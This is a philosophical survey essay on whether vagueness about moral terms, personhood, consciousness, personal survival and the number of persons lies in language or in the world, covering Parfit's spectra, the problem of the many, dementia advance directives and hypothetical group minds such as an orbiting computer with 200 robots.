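Sud accepts that moral words keep their reference across communities that use them differently, but he still places the vagueness in language. He uses a version of conceptual role semantics on which "wrong" refers to whatever property makes it most rational to go from "that act is wrong" to blaming the person who did it. Which acts people call wrong does not affect what the word refers to. People on moral twin earth call different acts wrong, but they also go from "that act is wrong" to blame, so their word refers to the same property as ours.

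He then explains how the word can be vague. Suppose it is a borderline case of wrongness to amputate an innocent bystander's arm to save five people. Suppose also that there are two exact properties, wrong₁ and wrong₂, and that the amputation has wrong₁ but not wrong₂. He thinks it would be incredible if blaming people for acts that are wrong₁ were determinately more rational than blaming them for acts that are wrong₂, or the reverse. The two may be equally rational, or it may be indeterminate which is more rational because "blame" and "rational" are themselves vague. Either way, it is indeterminate which property "wrong" refers to. Changing how we apply the word would not settle this, because how we apply it does not fix its reference.

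A similar account could work for "person". From "this being is a person" we infer conclusions about what we may not do to it. Two properties may make that inference equally rational: having developed as far as a typical 23-week fetus, and having developed as far as a typical 24-week fetus. If so, it is indeterminate which property "person" refers to, and it would remain indeterminate even if a community began to apply the word strictly from 24 weeks. The vagueness could therefore be in our words even if we could not remove it by a decision.

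Schoenfield thinks that a perfect language would inherit this vagueness. Sud answers that her test makes ontic vagueness too easy to find. Suppose somebody introduces the words "elecuark" and "quarton" and stipulates that one refers to the property of being an electron and the other to the property of being a quark, but does not say which is which. The sentence "this electron is an elecuark" is then indeterminate, although both words refer to fundamental properties. The indeterminacy comes from the unfinished definitions, not from the world. He concludes that vagueness is ontic only if it remains in a language whose words all have definite referents. Such a language could have separate words for wrong₁ and wrong₂, and humans need not be able to speak it.

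He also answers that the words of a perfect language might be used differently from ours. Its speakers might, for example, blame people very slightly more for doing what is wrong₂ than for doing what is only wrong₁. He sympathises with anyone who doubts that real speakers could draw such fine distinctions, but thinks this is only a reason not to judge whether the world is vague by the languages people can speak.

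This is a convincing reply to the argument from stable reference. But Sud acknowledges that a realist who puts moral vagueness in language has to believe in a great many exact moral properties that differ only very slightly from one another. Either all of them are fundamental, or they rest on a few fundamental moral properties that nobody has discovered. Someone who became a realist because she thought being a person was a single property that a fetus either has or lacks may find these many properties as hard to accept as a vague world.

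### Does it matter if usage can settle the question?

Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, takes the option that Schoenfield thought hopeless. On this account, usage helps fix what "permissible" refers to, and its reference can shift. Wen borrows an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island without anyone deciding on the change, allegedly because Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors. Likewise, the way we use moral words affects what they mean but doesn't control it, just as people contribute to global warming but can't choose the temperature.

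Wen uses this to answer the anthropologist story. Following Abasnezhad, Wen denies that usage data are enough to fix whether a word applies to an act. Wen also reports Hawthorne's related point that learning which property a word refers to is different from learning whether a particular act has that property. For example, if surveys showed that "permissible" refers to the property of violating nobody's rights, Cheryl would still have to work out whether the abortion violates anybody's rights.

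Hawthorne's point is good when the surveys yield a general description like this. It helps less in Schoenfield's story, where the data show that every meaning consistent with usage counts an abortion at 150 days as permissible. The comparison with global warming doesn't remove the difficulty either, because we can study everything that affects the climate even though we can't control it. Likewise, if usage is only one of several influences on what "permissible" means, the anthropologist could collect data on the others. Unless some of those influences were moral, it would be just as strange for Cheryl to rely on those data.

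Wen's choice of sharpenings is also a problem. Wen illustrates them with a pro-abortion philosopher who applies "permissible" to an abortion at 150 days and an anti-abortion activist who does not. But these two, like Larmer and Tooley, disagree about morality, so they aren't making one vague word precise.

Wen concedes that the account may not satisfy robust realists and suggests that they settle for minimal realism. On that view, "it is a fact that genocide is wrong" means nothing more than "genocide is wrong", and there are moral truths but no special moral properties that make them true. This would remove much of the conflict, but it gives up the first step of Schoenfield's argument, so it doesn't show that her conclusion fails to follow.

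### Could the world be vague?

It is hard to say what it would mean for the world itself to make a fetus a borderline person. Barnes and Williams offered an answer in *A Theory of Metaphysical Indeterminacy* (2011). Roughly, there are many possible ways for the world to be, all of them exact, and reality leaves unsettled which one obtains. The fetus at 22 weeks is a person in some of them and not in others. In each of them it either is or is not a person, so "it is a person or it is not" is true, as it is for supervaluationists. But supervaluationists think the world is settled, and that it is unsettled only which of many exact meanings our words have.

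Akiba (2015) objects in *How Barnes and Williams have failed to present an intelligible ontic theory* that Barnes and Williams's possible worlds are only sets of sentences, which, unlike reality, contain no material objects. Someone who thinks all vagueness is in language can agree that there are many such sets and that nothing settles which one is the correct description. Akiba therefore concludes that Barnes and Williams have not described anything their opponents must reject.

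They could reply that the sets of sentences only represent ways for things to be, as a map represents a coastline. The disagreement is then about why no set is determinately the right one. Supervaluationists attribute this to our language, while Barnes and Williams attribute it to the world. But the objection does show that both views can use the same formal theory. It becomes a theory about the world only when we add the claim that the world is the source of the indeterminacy, and the formal theory's worlds will not make that claim clearer to people who already found it unintelligible.

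Constantinescu argues that many moral realists can't accept vague moral properties. He focuses on non-naturalists, who hold that moral properties are objective and can't be reduced to natural ones such as causing pain. He argues that their view faces problems whether moral properties are vague or sharp.

If moral properties are vague, one theory is that speakers' judgements decide the borderline cases. Moral facts would then depend partly on us, which non-naturalists deny. On another theory, from Gideon Rosen and Nicholas Smith, a vague property covers a range of exact ones, as "blue" covers many exact shades. A vague property then seems to be just a long list of exact ones joined by "or". If the listed properties are natural, the moral property looks reducible to them. If they are exact moral properties, the theory still relies on sharp moral properties.

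If the properties are sharp, epistemicists have to accept reasons that nobody could ever discover, like the exact limit on the psychotherapist Abe's time with his patient. Constantinescu adds that small differences in natural facts shouldn't make big differences to moral ones. A pencil doesn't go from long to short by losing a nanometre, so a fetus shouldn't become a person in a nanosecond.

This last principle is doubtful as a general rule. A single vote can decide an election, although who wins depends on nothing but the votes. People make election rules, however, and non-naturalists would have to explain why morality should work like them. His case against vague properties is also incomplete, because it depends on treating them as lists of exact ones. Barnes and Williams's theory doesn't require this, so a non-naturalist who finds their theory intelligible could accept it.

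### Vagueness in our attitudes

Expressivists seem at first to avoid the choice between vagueness in words and vagueness in the world. They hold that someone who calls an act wrong is expressing an attitude towards it, such as disapproval, rather than describing it. If there are no moral properties for moral words to describe, expressivists do not have to say whether those properties are vague.

But expressivists still need to say what is special about a borderline case. Baima (2014), in *The Problem of Ethical Vagueness for Expressivism*, argued that they can't do this adequately. Someone can be torn about an act, or not care about it, without thinking it a borderline case. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and moral vagueness*, adds that most philosophers take borderline claims to differ from clear ones in whether they are true, and it is hard to see what this means if moral claims express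 attitudes. He explains moral vagueness as a kind of resistance to inquiry. Roughly, to regard an abortion at 150 days as a borderline case is to regard its permissibility as a question that inquiry can't settle. He shows that expressivists can combine this idea with several views on whether borderline claims are true.

This fits the incubator case well, since the complete record of the embryo's development seemed to leave nothing to investigate. But inquiry has also failed to settle other moral questions, including the one that divides Larmer and Tooley, neither of whom considers the zygote a borderline case. An account like Gamester's therefore has to distinguish questions that inquiry can't settle because they are vague from questions on which people merely never agree.

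### Borderline consciousness

The verbal view seems least plausible for consciousness. Suppose biologists know everything about a snail's nervous system and ask whether the snail feels anything when somebody steps on it. It seems that the snail either feels something or doesn't, and that no decision about how to use the word "feel" could change which. If personhood depends on consciousness, as many people think, then any vagueness about consciousness is also vagueness about persons.

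The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defended borderline consciousness in 2023 by arguing that there are only four options:

- Nothing is conscious.
- Everything is conscious.
- Some things are conscious and others are not, with a sharp line between them.
- Some things are borderline cases, neither determinately conscious nor determinately not conscious.

He thinks that anyone who takes consciousness to be a natural phenomenon should reject the first three options and accept that there are borderline cases. We are conscious, so it isn't true that nothing is, and hardly anyone believes that a stone is conscious. A sharp line would have to fall somewhere in a gradual series, such as our ancestors back to the first cells, the growth of a fetus, or the minutes in which someone wakes up. Two animals that differed by almost nothing would then differ completely in whether they had any experience.

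Gradual causes sometimes have sudden effects, as when a slowly heated fuse melts, and someone who believes in a sharp line could appeal to such cases. But these effects are sudden only by ordinary standards, which does not give us an exact line. The fuse takes time to melt, and for part of that time it is unclear whether it has melted yet.

The usual objection is that we can't conceive of a state in which it is indeterminate whether there is any experience at all. A very faint pain or a blurry view of a room is still definitely an experience. Whenever we try to imagine what such an indeterminate case is like, we end up imagining an experience.

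Schwitzgebel replies that this test is unfair. When we imagine a state from the inside, or remember what it was like, we imagine or remember an experience that is definitely there, so borderline cases would fail the test even if they were common. This reply removes the objection's main support, but it doesn't give us a positive idea of what a borderline case would be. People who find the fourth option unintelligible will probably keep looking for a mistake in the argument against the third.

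The philosopher Michael Antony argued in 2006 that if consciousness is sharp, meaning always definitely present or absent, most familiar theories of it are false. Suppose a theory identifies consciousness with large groups of brain cells firing together. "Large" and "together" are vague, so there are brains in which it is indeterminate whether this is happening. If consciousness is sharp, it can't be the same thing as that process. The theorist could choose an exact number of cells and an exact limit on the timing, but it would be strange if a single cell made the difference between a mind and no mind. The problem also affects dualists, who think that consciousness is not physical, if they believe that it appears whenever a brain reaches a certain complexity. They would need a law of nature that sets an exact threshold for something as messy as a brain.

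If a snail is a borderline case of consciousness, the vagueness could still be in the word "conscious". Someone who thinks that consciousness is a brain process can say that the word is indeterminate between several slightly different processes, and that the snail has some of them but not others. People who reject the verbal view of vagueness in general will reject it here too. But if "conscious" refers to a single fundamental phenomenon, as many philosophers think, then there aren't several processes it could refer to, and the vagueness would have to be in the phenomenon itself. Consciousness may therefore be the best place to look for ontic vagueness.

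Machines could provide cases of this kind. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a central "workspace" makes it available to many specialised processes at once, such as those for memory, speech and planning. An engineer could build an AI system in which some information reaches only some of these processes, or reaches them after a delay. The theory sets no exact number of processes that must receive the information, so on this theory it would be indeterminate whether the system was conscious, even if we knew all of its code.

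## Can it be indeterminate whether a person survives?

A patient can clearly be a person both before and after an operation, yet if the surgeon has changed them enough, it may be unclear whether they are the same person. On a psychological criterion, the patient survives if enough of their memories and character carry over. On a physical criterion, their brain and body must continue to exist and support consciousness. Since memories and cells can be lost a few at a time, either criterion seems bound to have borderline cases. Many people find this harder to accept than a borderline heap, because it would mean that "Will I be alive tomorrow?" sometimes has no answer.

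### Two descriptions of one operation

In *The Self and the Future* (1970), Bernard Williams imagined a machine that swaps the information in the brains of two people, A and B. Before the swap, an experimenter tells them that one of the resulting people will get $100,000 and the other will be tortured, and asks each to choose, selfishly, who should get what. Suppose A chooses to give the money to the person with B's body, but the experimenter tortures that person instead. The victim will remember making the choice and complain that he didn't get what he asked for. It is natural to say that the victim is A, and that A and B have swapped bodies.

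Williams then describes the operation differently. Someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, and that by then you will have lost your memory, your character will have changed, and you will have false memories that fit another person's life. You would still fear the torture, and you would also dread going mad. But the same things happen to the person with A's body in the first story.

To find out where A's fear should stop, Williams sets out a series of cases, each ending in torture:

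1. A loses his memory.
2. A's character changes as well.
3. A also acquires invented memories.
4. The new memories and character fit a real person, B.
5. They come from B's brain, and B is left as he was.
6. B's brain also receives A's information.

A seems to have no reason to stop being afraid at any of these steps. The last step changes only what happens to B. Someone who thinks A moves into B's body in case 6 has to say that the person with A's body is no longer A. But that person is exactly the same in case 5, where nobody else has a better claim to be A, so on this view A would not exist in case 5.

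Williams thinks that calling some of the cases borderline, and refusing to draw a line, may satisfy an observer but is useless to A. If you know that one of five people, possibly you, will be hurt, you feel both fear and hope about something that will turn out one way or the other. In a borderline case, it won't turn out either way. Nor can A expect a pain that is only partly his. If he imagines how the torture will feel to him, he has assumed that he will be there, and if he thinks he can't imagine it, he seems to have assumed that he won't. Settling the matter by convention is worse. A court can decide who owns a piece of property after bewildering changes, but a decision about whom to call "A" gives A no reason to feel safer.

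### Parfit's three spectra

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, replaced Williams's few cases with long series in which neighbouring cases differ by almost nothing.

In the Psychological Spectrum, a surgeon has many switches. Each one replaces a few of your memories with apparent memories of Napoleon's life, or makes your character slightly more like his. The cases range from one where the surgeon flips no switches to one where he flips them all, and the person who wakes up in your body has Napoleon's character and none of your memories. It is hard to believe that losing a few more memories could be the difference between life and death, so it seems that you survive in every case, even the last.

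In the Physical Spectrum, scientists replace some percentage of your cells, such as 1, 50 or 99 per cent, with exact duplicates. At the far end of the spectrum, they destroy your brain and body and build a replica out of new matter. Whoever wakes up always thinks and remembers just as you do. You would surely survive the replacement of 1 per cent, and it is hard to believe that replacing slightly more would kill you. Parfit says most people find it least implausible that you survive in all of these cases too.

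Both conclusions can be true if either kind of continuity is enough for survival. Parfit therefore combines the two series. In the Combined Spectrum, the new cells are not duplicates of yours but make you gradually more like Greta Garbo at thirty. After a small operation, you have lost a few memories and acquired a liking for acting. Near the far end, the person who wakes up is just like Garbo except for a few of your habits and apparent memories. In the last case, the scientists destroy your brain and body and make a replica of Garbo out of new matter. You clearly don't survive this, so we can no longer say that you survive in every case.

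Parfit thinks this leaves two options. Either there is a sharp line somewhere in the series, or "Will it be me?" is an empty question in the middle cases. He means that "it will be me" and "it will be someone like me" would then describe the same outcome. If you knew exactly which cells and memories would remain, there would be nothing further to find out. He compares people to clubs. If two similar clubs exist at the same time, which one you belong to is a real question. But if a club stops meeting and some people later start one with the same name and rules, whether it is the same club may be an empty question.

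### A hidden line

We couldn't find a line between the patients who are you and those who aren't by carrying out the operations in the Combined Spectrum. One patient would be the first to deny being you, but his denial wouldn't show that he was someone else. Parfit accepts that there could have been evidence of a line. If memory and character depended on an indivisible soul, replacing brain cells might make no difference up to a certain point and then suddenly produce a stranger. But what we know about brains suggests that memory and character can be lost bit by bit.

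Epistemicists can believe in a sharp line without believing in souls, because they can say that our use of the words "same person" fixes it. This answers Parfit's question about what could make one patient you and the next patient someone else. But the two patients still differ by only a few cells and a memory or so, and it would be strange to look forward to waking up as one of them and regard the other outcome as death. Parfit makes this objection to people who would stipulate a line in order to have an answer. It seems equally good against a line that our usage fixed without anyone noticing, so such a line could exist without being worth worrying about.

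### Does identity matter?

Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is how strongly the later person is connected to you by memory, character and the like, rather than identity. This connection comes in degrees. If the person who wakes up is connected to you to degree 0.6, you have reason to care about that person's future about 0.6 times as much as you would about your own.

David Lewis tried to keep the ordinary view that identity matters. He thought of a person as a series of momentary stages, with two stages belonging to the same person if the psychological connection between them is above some threshold. No threshold is uniquely correct, so each admissible one gives a sharpening of "same person". If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, stages connected to degree 0.6 belong to the same person on 60 per cent of the sharpenings, and the degree to which it is determinate that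 you survive equals the degree of connection.

Robert Williams, whose work on sharpenings came up earlier, argues in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival* (2014) that this isn't enough. Suppose a woman cares only about herself and, on 60 per cent of the sharpenings, will survive an operation. Lewis hasn't said how much she should care about what happens afterwards. If only claims that hold on every sharpening are true, "I will survive" isn't true, and she should have no confidence in it. If holding on one sharpening is enough for truth, she should be certain of it. If exactly one sharpening is correct but it is indeterminate which, it is also indeterminate how confident she should be.

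Williams shows which answer Lewis needs. Suppose the patient's life before the operation is worth *s* to her, and the life after it is worth *g* to whoever has it.

1. If connection is what matters, the operation has a value of *s* + 0.6*g* for her.
2. If identity is what matters, its value is *s* + *g* if she survives and *s* if she does not.
3. If her confidence that she will survive is *c*, the value in step 2 averages out at *c*(*s* + *g*) + (1 − *c*)*s*, which equals *s* + *cg*.
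4. Unless *g* is zero, the values in steps 1 and 3 are equal only if *c* = 0.6.

If identity and connection both matter, a person's confidence that she will survive must equal the share of sharpenings (ways of making the vague terms precise) on which she does. This result fits a theory on which truth comes in degrees, measured by that share. Someone who rejects either Parfit's pattern of concern or the claim that identity matters can reject the conclusion.

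Spreading the thresholds evenly from 0 to 1 is also hard to defend. It implies that a woman who has lost a twentieth of her psychological connections is only 0.95 determinately the same person, although it seems very clear that she has survived. If the admissible thresholds run only from 0.3 to 0.7, she determinately survives. But then someone connected to degree 0.6 survives on (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.7 − 0.3), or 75 per cent, of the sharpenings, so the degree to which identity is determinate no longer equals the degree of connection.

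Bernard Williams's complaint also remains. A confidence of 0.6 suits someone waiting for a result, and here there is none. The woman can use Robert Williams's account to decide what to choose, but it doesn't help her imagine the prospect. Perhaps she shouldn't expect it to, since imagination may be as poor a test here as Schwitzgebel thought it was for borderline consciousness.

### Evans's proof

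In a one-page article, Evans (1978), in *Can There Be Vague Objects?*, tried to prove that identity itself can't be vague. In words, his argument is this:

1. Suppose it is indeterminate whether *a* is *b*.
2. Then *b* has the property of being a thing such that it is indeterminate whether *a* is that thing.
3. It is not indeterminate whether *a* is *a*.
4. So *a* does not have this property.
5. If *a* and *b* were the same thing, they would have all the same properties. So *a* is not *b*.

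Evans took his conclusion, that *a* is not *b*, to contradict his first step, that it is indeterminate whether *a* is *b*. Strictly, they contradict each other only if we add that *a* is definitely not *b*. Evans pointed out that, if the logic of "definitely" is strong enough, we can put that word in front of each step and derive this stronger conclusion. But in that logic, whatever is indeterminate is definitely indeterminate, which anyone who believes in higher-order vagueness will reject.

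The usual reply is that the proof does not apply to vagueness in names. According to the University of Manchester's notes on his letters, Lewis thought that many readers had misunderstood Evans, and that the argument supports the view that vagueness is in language. The second step assumes that "*b*" picks out one definite thing. Let "Early" name whoever goes into the operating theatre and "Late" whoever comes out. On some sharpenings both names refer to one long-lived person, and on others they refer to two people with shorter lives. "Early is Late" is then indeterminate, but no single thing has the strange property in step 2. Robert Williams relies on this reply.

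Evans's proof is therefore a problem mainly for people who think that persons themselves are vague. *Evans' Argument and Vague Objects* (2021) offers them a reply. It argues that because Mount Everest has no precise boundaries, the proof must contain a mistake, and it gives a model of vague objects. Lewis's supporters would answer that "Everest" is a vague name with many exact masses of rock as candidates. That answer is harder to accept for the word "I". If a patient said "I" before the operation, it would be indeterminate whether the word referred to someone who dies on the table or to someone who lives for years afterwards.

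### A directive written before dementia

People who expect to lose the ability to make medical decisions can leave instructions for their later care, called an advance directive (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*). Severe dementia is probably the closest real case to Parfit's Psychological Spectrum, although in Parfit's version Napoleon's memories replace the lost ones.

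*Advance directives in dementia care* (Shelton and Geppert, 2024) discusses a case that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin introduced in 1993. Margo has advanced dementia. She spends hours looking happily at the same magazines, responds to the people around her and eats heartily. Years earlier, she made clear that she did not want anyone to extend her life if she reached this state. If she now gets a pneumonia that antibiotics would easily cure, should her doctors treat it?

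Dworkin thought they should respect her earlier wish. He argued that people care about what kind of life they lead as a whole, including how it ends, as well as about having pleasant experiences, and that Margo could judge this only before her illness. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, he also held that personal identity survives severe dementia, so the woman with the magazines is the same person who made the decision.

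Dresser (1995) replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. Dresser (2018) added in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* that we have duties to protect the interests of people with disabilities. She has also warned that people who write directives may not foresee what living with dementia would be like for them. Jaworska argues in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, which gives their present wishes more authority than Dworkin allowed.

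These arguments against Dworkin work even if Margo is the same person as before. *Advance Directives and the Problem of Personal Identity* (Buccafurni 2004) separately discusses the objection that she is not. On a psychological criterion of identity, the directive might be one person's instruction about another person's medical care. Its author's disappearance would not by itself cancel the directive, since a will takes effect after its author has died. But a will disposes of what belonged to its author, and nobody may dispose of another person's life in this way.

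On a physical criterion, there is little doubt that the patient, Margo, is the person who wrote the directive. Bernard Williams's second story supports this answer. If a doctor had told Margo, while she was healthy, that she would be in agony once she was severely demented, she would have been afraid for herself. On a psychological criterion, it is probably indeterminate at some stage of the illness whether the patient is the author.

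When dementia has made it a borderline matter whether the patient is still the person who wrote the directive, epistemicists would say that the directive is either her own or a stranger's, and that nobody can know which. Supervaluationists would say that it is her own on some sharpenings of "same person" but not on others. If a directive has authority only over its author, it is then indeterminate whether this one has authority over her. Parfit's view gives a more definite answer if we suppose that authority, like concern, weakens as psychological connections do. But the directive would then lose force as the dementia progressed, and would be weakest at the stage it was written for.

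Robert Williams's calculation concerns how much the earlier Margo should care, for her own sake, about what happens to the later one. It doesn't determine what weight the doctors should give the directive, because caring about someone's future is different from having the right to decide it.

The content of the wish matters too. Suppose Margo had also asked for her favourite records to be played to her. If it is indeterminate whether she is still the person who asked, playing them does no harm as long as she enjoys the music. But withholding the antibiotics could end the happy life of someone who never asked for that.

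## Can it be indeterminate how many persons there are?

It may be unclear whether Margo is the woman who wrote the directive, but nobody doubts that there is one person in her bed. Philosophers have found it hard to explain why there is only one. They call this the problem of the many, and Peter Unger and P. T. Geach both published versions of it in 1980.

Lewis (1993), in *Many, but Almost One*, describes a cat, Tibbles, alone on a mat. Suppose Tibbles is shedding and has 1,000 hairs so loose that it is unclear whether they are still part of him. If we include all of these hairs or leave out any one, we get 1,001 slightly different collections of cat parts. If we may leave out any combination of them, we get 2¹⁰⁰⁰ collections, a 302-digit number. Each seems as good a candidate for being Tibbles as the others, yet there is one cat on the mat.

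People shed skin and sweat, so the problem arises for them too. Suppose a woman called Charlie is alone in a room.

1. Billions of collections of atoms, differing only in a few doubtful atoms at the edges, are equally good candidates for being Charlie.
2. Each collection makes up an object, and different collections make up different objects.
3. If one of these objects is a person, so are the others, because they don't differ in any way that could matter.
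4. If two different objects in the room are persons, there are at least two persons in the room.
5. So there are either billions of persons in the room or none.

The only other possibility seems to be that one candidate is a person and the rest are not, for no reason.

A better criterion for "person" would not help settle how many persons there are. *Introduction: Vagueness and Ontology* (Keil 2013) explains that the heap paradox is about which kind of thing something is, while the problem of the many is about which of many candidates a particular thing is. Neighbouring stages of an embryo differ slightly in development, so a criterion could at least rank them. But two candidates for being Charlie may have the same number of atoms, one with an extra atom on the left and the other with an extra atom on the right, so a criterion might have no basis for ranking them.

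### Why the number matters

If there were billions of people in Charlie's chair, stepping on her toe would hurt billions of people. The number of people would also depend on trivial facts. If Charlie has 30 doubtful skin cells, and we may include or leave out each one, there are 2³⁰ candidates, or about 1.1 billion. A man with 32 doubtful cells has about 4.3 billion. He would deserve four times as many votes as Charlie, and a doctor who wanted to save the greater number of persons would have to save him rather than two people like Charlie.

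Nobody would accept this, so a solution has to explain why Charlie should count only once morally, as well as why "there is one person in the room" is true.

### Nobody, billions, or a hidden winner

Unger's first solution was that there are no clouds, cats or people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* notes that we could then no longer name or point to a person, because there would be none. The view also doesn't solve the moral problem, because if we protected "person-like arrangements of atoms" instead of persons, there would be billions of those in the chair. In his later paper *The Mental Problems of the Many*, Unger says he blushes to recall these arguments, and he treats his own existence as undeniable.

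A few philosophers accept that there are billions of people in the room. They point out that we often ignore things when we count. Someone who says "there's no beer" means there is none in the house, and someone who says "there's one person in there" may likewise be ignoring the other candidates. But Hud Hudson noticed that when Charlie raises her arm, all the others have to raise theirs. If two people could never act differently from each other, we would normally say that at most one of them was acting freely.

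Epistemicists can say that exactly one candidate is Charlie and that nobody can know which. Ned Markosian also allows only one, because he holds that only one of the collections makes up an object at all, and that nothing explains why it is that one. Terence Horgan finds it incredible that facts like this could have no explanation. Not knowing which candidate is Charlie would at least do less practical harm than not knowing when in pregnancy a person begins to exist, because a doctor would do the same things to save Charlie whichever candidate she was. But it is hard to believe that a candidate with the same brain and one skin cell fewer is not a person.

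### Counting overlapping things as one

Lewis offered two solutions. On one, all the candidates are cats, or persons, but they overlap so much that we count them as one. He pointed out that we don't always count by strict identity. If a man who has trouble walking asks how many roads he must cross, and two roads merge where he will cross, the useful answer is "one".

The candidates can differ a great deal. If it is unclear whether Fred's attached garage is part of his house, one candidate includes the garage and another doesn't, yet Fred has one house. Dan López de Sa suggests that we usually count only things that don't overlap at all. That works for Fred's house, but conjoined twins who share organs overlap, and they are two people. C. S. Sutton's version does better with the twins. She thinks we avoid counting things separately when they overlap substantially, and she measures overlap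 by the roles they play, not by how much material they share.

Charlie's billion candidates share nearly all of one brain. If pain is a process in that brain, they share one pain, so calling them "almost one" does not overlook a billion separate pains. A single fire can be in a kitchen, a flat and a building at once without being three fires. The candidates would also lose one future if Charlie died, and they make one choice when she votes. The harms multiply only if we count the owners of a pain or a life separately from the pain or the life itself.

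On Lewis's other solution, each sharpening of "person" picks out exactly one candidate, so "there is exactly one person in the room" is true on every sharpening, although no candidate is determinately that person. Lewis compared this to owing someone a horse without owing them any particular horse. The solution also gives the right moral count, because "exactly one person was hurt" is determinately true when somebody steps on Charlie's toe.

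When Charlie says "I am a person", it is as unclear which candidate "I" refers to as which candidate is a person. Her sentence is determinately true only if "I" and "person" pick out the same candidate on every sharpening. *Many Many Problems* (Weatherson 2003) discusses several objections to this solution. Weatherson's own theory is that a sharpening makes one candidate the most natural thing to talk about, and both words then refer to it.

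Robert Williams raised a different problem. Supervaluationists often explain the sorites paradox by saying that we confuse "definitely, there is a last day of childhood" with "there is a day that is definitely the last", and so reject the first claim because the second is false. If we regularly made this mistake, we would also deny that there is a person in Charlie's chair, because no candidate is definitely that person, but nobody denies this. So supervaluationists need a different explanation of the sorites or a different solution to the problem of the many. Lewis thought his two solutions supported each other, but López de Sa (2014), in *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many*, argues against the one that uses sharpenings and defends the other.

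### Many tasters and many choosers

Unger thinks these solutions may be good enough for clouds and stomachs but not for minds. When he eats a piece of chocolate, we could say that one digestive system is digesting it or that billions of overlapping ones are, and it hardly matters which. But he finds it incredible that billions of people are tasting the chocolate, each believing he is the only one.

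Sharpenings don't obviously help with this. On each sharpening, one candidate is conscious and the others are not, although the same neurons are firing in all of them. *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* argues that physicalists' best ways to avoid a crowd of conscious subjects have a consequence almost as bad, since they leave many nearby things in a state that differs only trivially from consciousness and matters about as much. Redefining "conscious" so that it applies to one candidate would not make the others matter less.

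The comparison with the fire is more promising, because it allows many things to contain one experience. Unger would resist it, because he finds it natural to think that an experience has only one owner.

He regards choice as an even bigger problem. Suppose he decides to imagine a cat, a dog or a horse, and is equally inclined to each. If there are billions of people in his chair and each chooses freely, roughly a third should choose each animal. It would be an astounding coincidence if they all chose a cat. But if they choose differently and he then types "dog", it is hard to see why only the people who chose a dog controlled the fingers.

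This argument assumes that the billions of choices are independent. If a choice is a process in the brain, the candidates share that process and will choose the same animal, which is no more surprising than their all having the same heartbeat. Unger would not accept this reply because he thinks that real choice can't be purely physical, but people who don't share that view of free will can accept it.

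Unger suggests that we take seriously the idea that each of us has a non-physical mind, although he admits that he can't yet believe it himself. Even this idea needs an extra assumption, because billions of overlapping brains might produce billions of souls. Unger supposes that particles arranged as they are in a brain tend to produce only one mind.

### Joining two brains

Everyone agrees that the right count for Charlie is one, but they disagree about how to reach it. In other cases there may be no right count. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, argue that the number of conscious subjects can be indeterminate, or even something other than a whole number.

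They define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that someone has together. For example, someone who tastes a cake dipped in tea, feels the warmth of the tea and remembers his childhood, all as parts of one experience, is one subject. They chose this notion, which is narrower than "person", because people most strongly resist the idea that the number of conscious subjects could be indeterminate. They expect the same conclusion to hold for most broader notions.

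Schwitzgebel and Nelson take their main case from the philosopher Luke Roelofs. Two separate conscious brains are joined one nerve connection at a time until there is a single unified mind. Schwitzgebel's argument for borderline consciousness carries over to this case. Unless the number of subjects never changes, either a single connection turns two subjects into one or there is a stage with no definite number. Anyone who thinks the change is always sharp has to say that no possible way of joining two minds passes through an unclear stage. Schwitzgebel and Nelson know of no good argument for such a sweeping claim.

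They also describe what an unclear stage could be like. Two aliens each have a million experiences of their own but share a small piece of brain and, through it, one experience, the faint sound of a distant motor. These are plausibly two subjects. Now suppose instead that they share a million experiences, and only the experiences of a green dot and a red dot are separate. Each dot is experienced together with all the shared experiences but not with the other dot. This looks like one slightly divided subject. If the first case gradually turned into the second, neither "one" nor "two" would be clearly right at some point in the middle.

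Counting overlapping bundles of experiences separately, as a mathematician counts {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} as two sets, could keep the number of subjects whole, but it would count a mind with one stray experience as two subjects, even if that mind worked almost exactly like one. The method also doesn't help when it is unclear whether two experiences go together.

The usual objection is that we can't imagine being an indeterminate number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply, as with borderline consciousness, that this test is unfair because it requires us to imagine, as one unified experience, something that is not unified. Other objections depend on particular theories. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a mathematical measure of how integrated a system is, always gives a whole number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find this implausible, because a tiny change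 in structure can then make a huge difference to the number. If the unity of experience is a fundamental feature of the world, and nothing fundamental is vague, it can't be vague whether two experiences are unified. That would rule out indeterminate unity but not unity that comes in exact degrees.

### Aleph and the 200 robots

An earlier paper, *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (2023), describes what Schwitzgebel and Nelson call an ancillary mind, based on a science fiction novel by Ann Leckie. In their example, a computer called Aleph orbits a planet and is in constant contact with 200 humanoid robots on the surface. They assume that computers can be conscious and that what matters is how information flows.

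If Aleph does all the thinking and the robots only send it pictures and sound, there is one mind. If the robots do all the thinking and Aleph only passes on messages, there are 200. If Aleph and the robots all think for themselves and exchange short messages, there are 201.

In a system between these extremes, sixteen robots might judge that half the flowers in a field are blue while four judge that 70 per cent are, and Aleph would send back the weighted average, 54 per cent. If a robot's own plan to pick one flower had a strength of 3.4, and Aleph's plan for it to pick another had a strength of 2.6, the robot would pick the first. With fast enough connections, it would be hard to say whether two minds had disagreed or one mind had hesitated.

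The number of persons matters for ordinary moral questions. If someone destroys the whole system, they may have killed one person or 201. If a robot makes a promise, it may be unclear whether the others have to keep it. And if Aleph sends a robot into a volcano, this could be like ordering someone to commit suicide or like sacrificing one's own finger.

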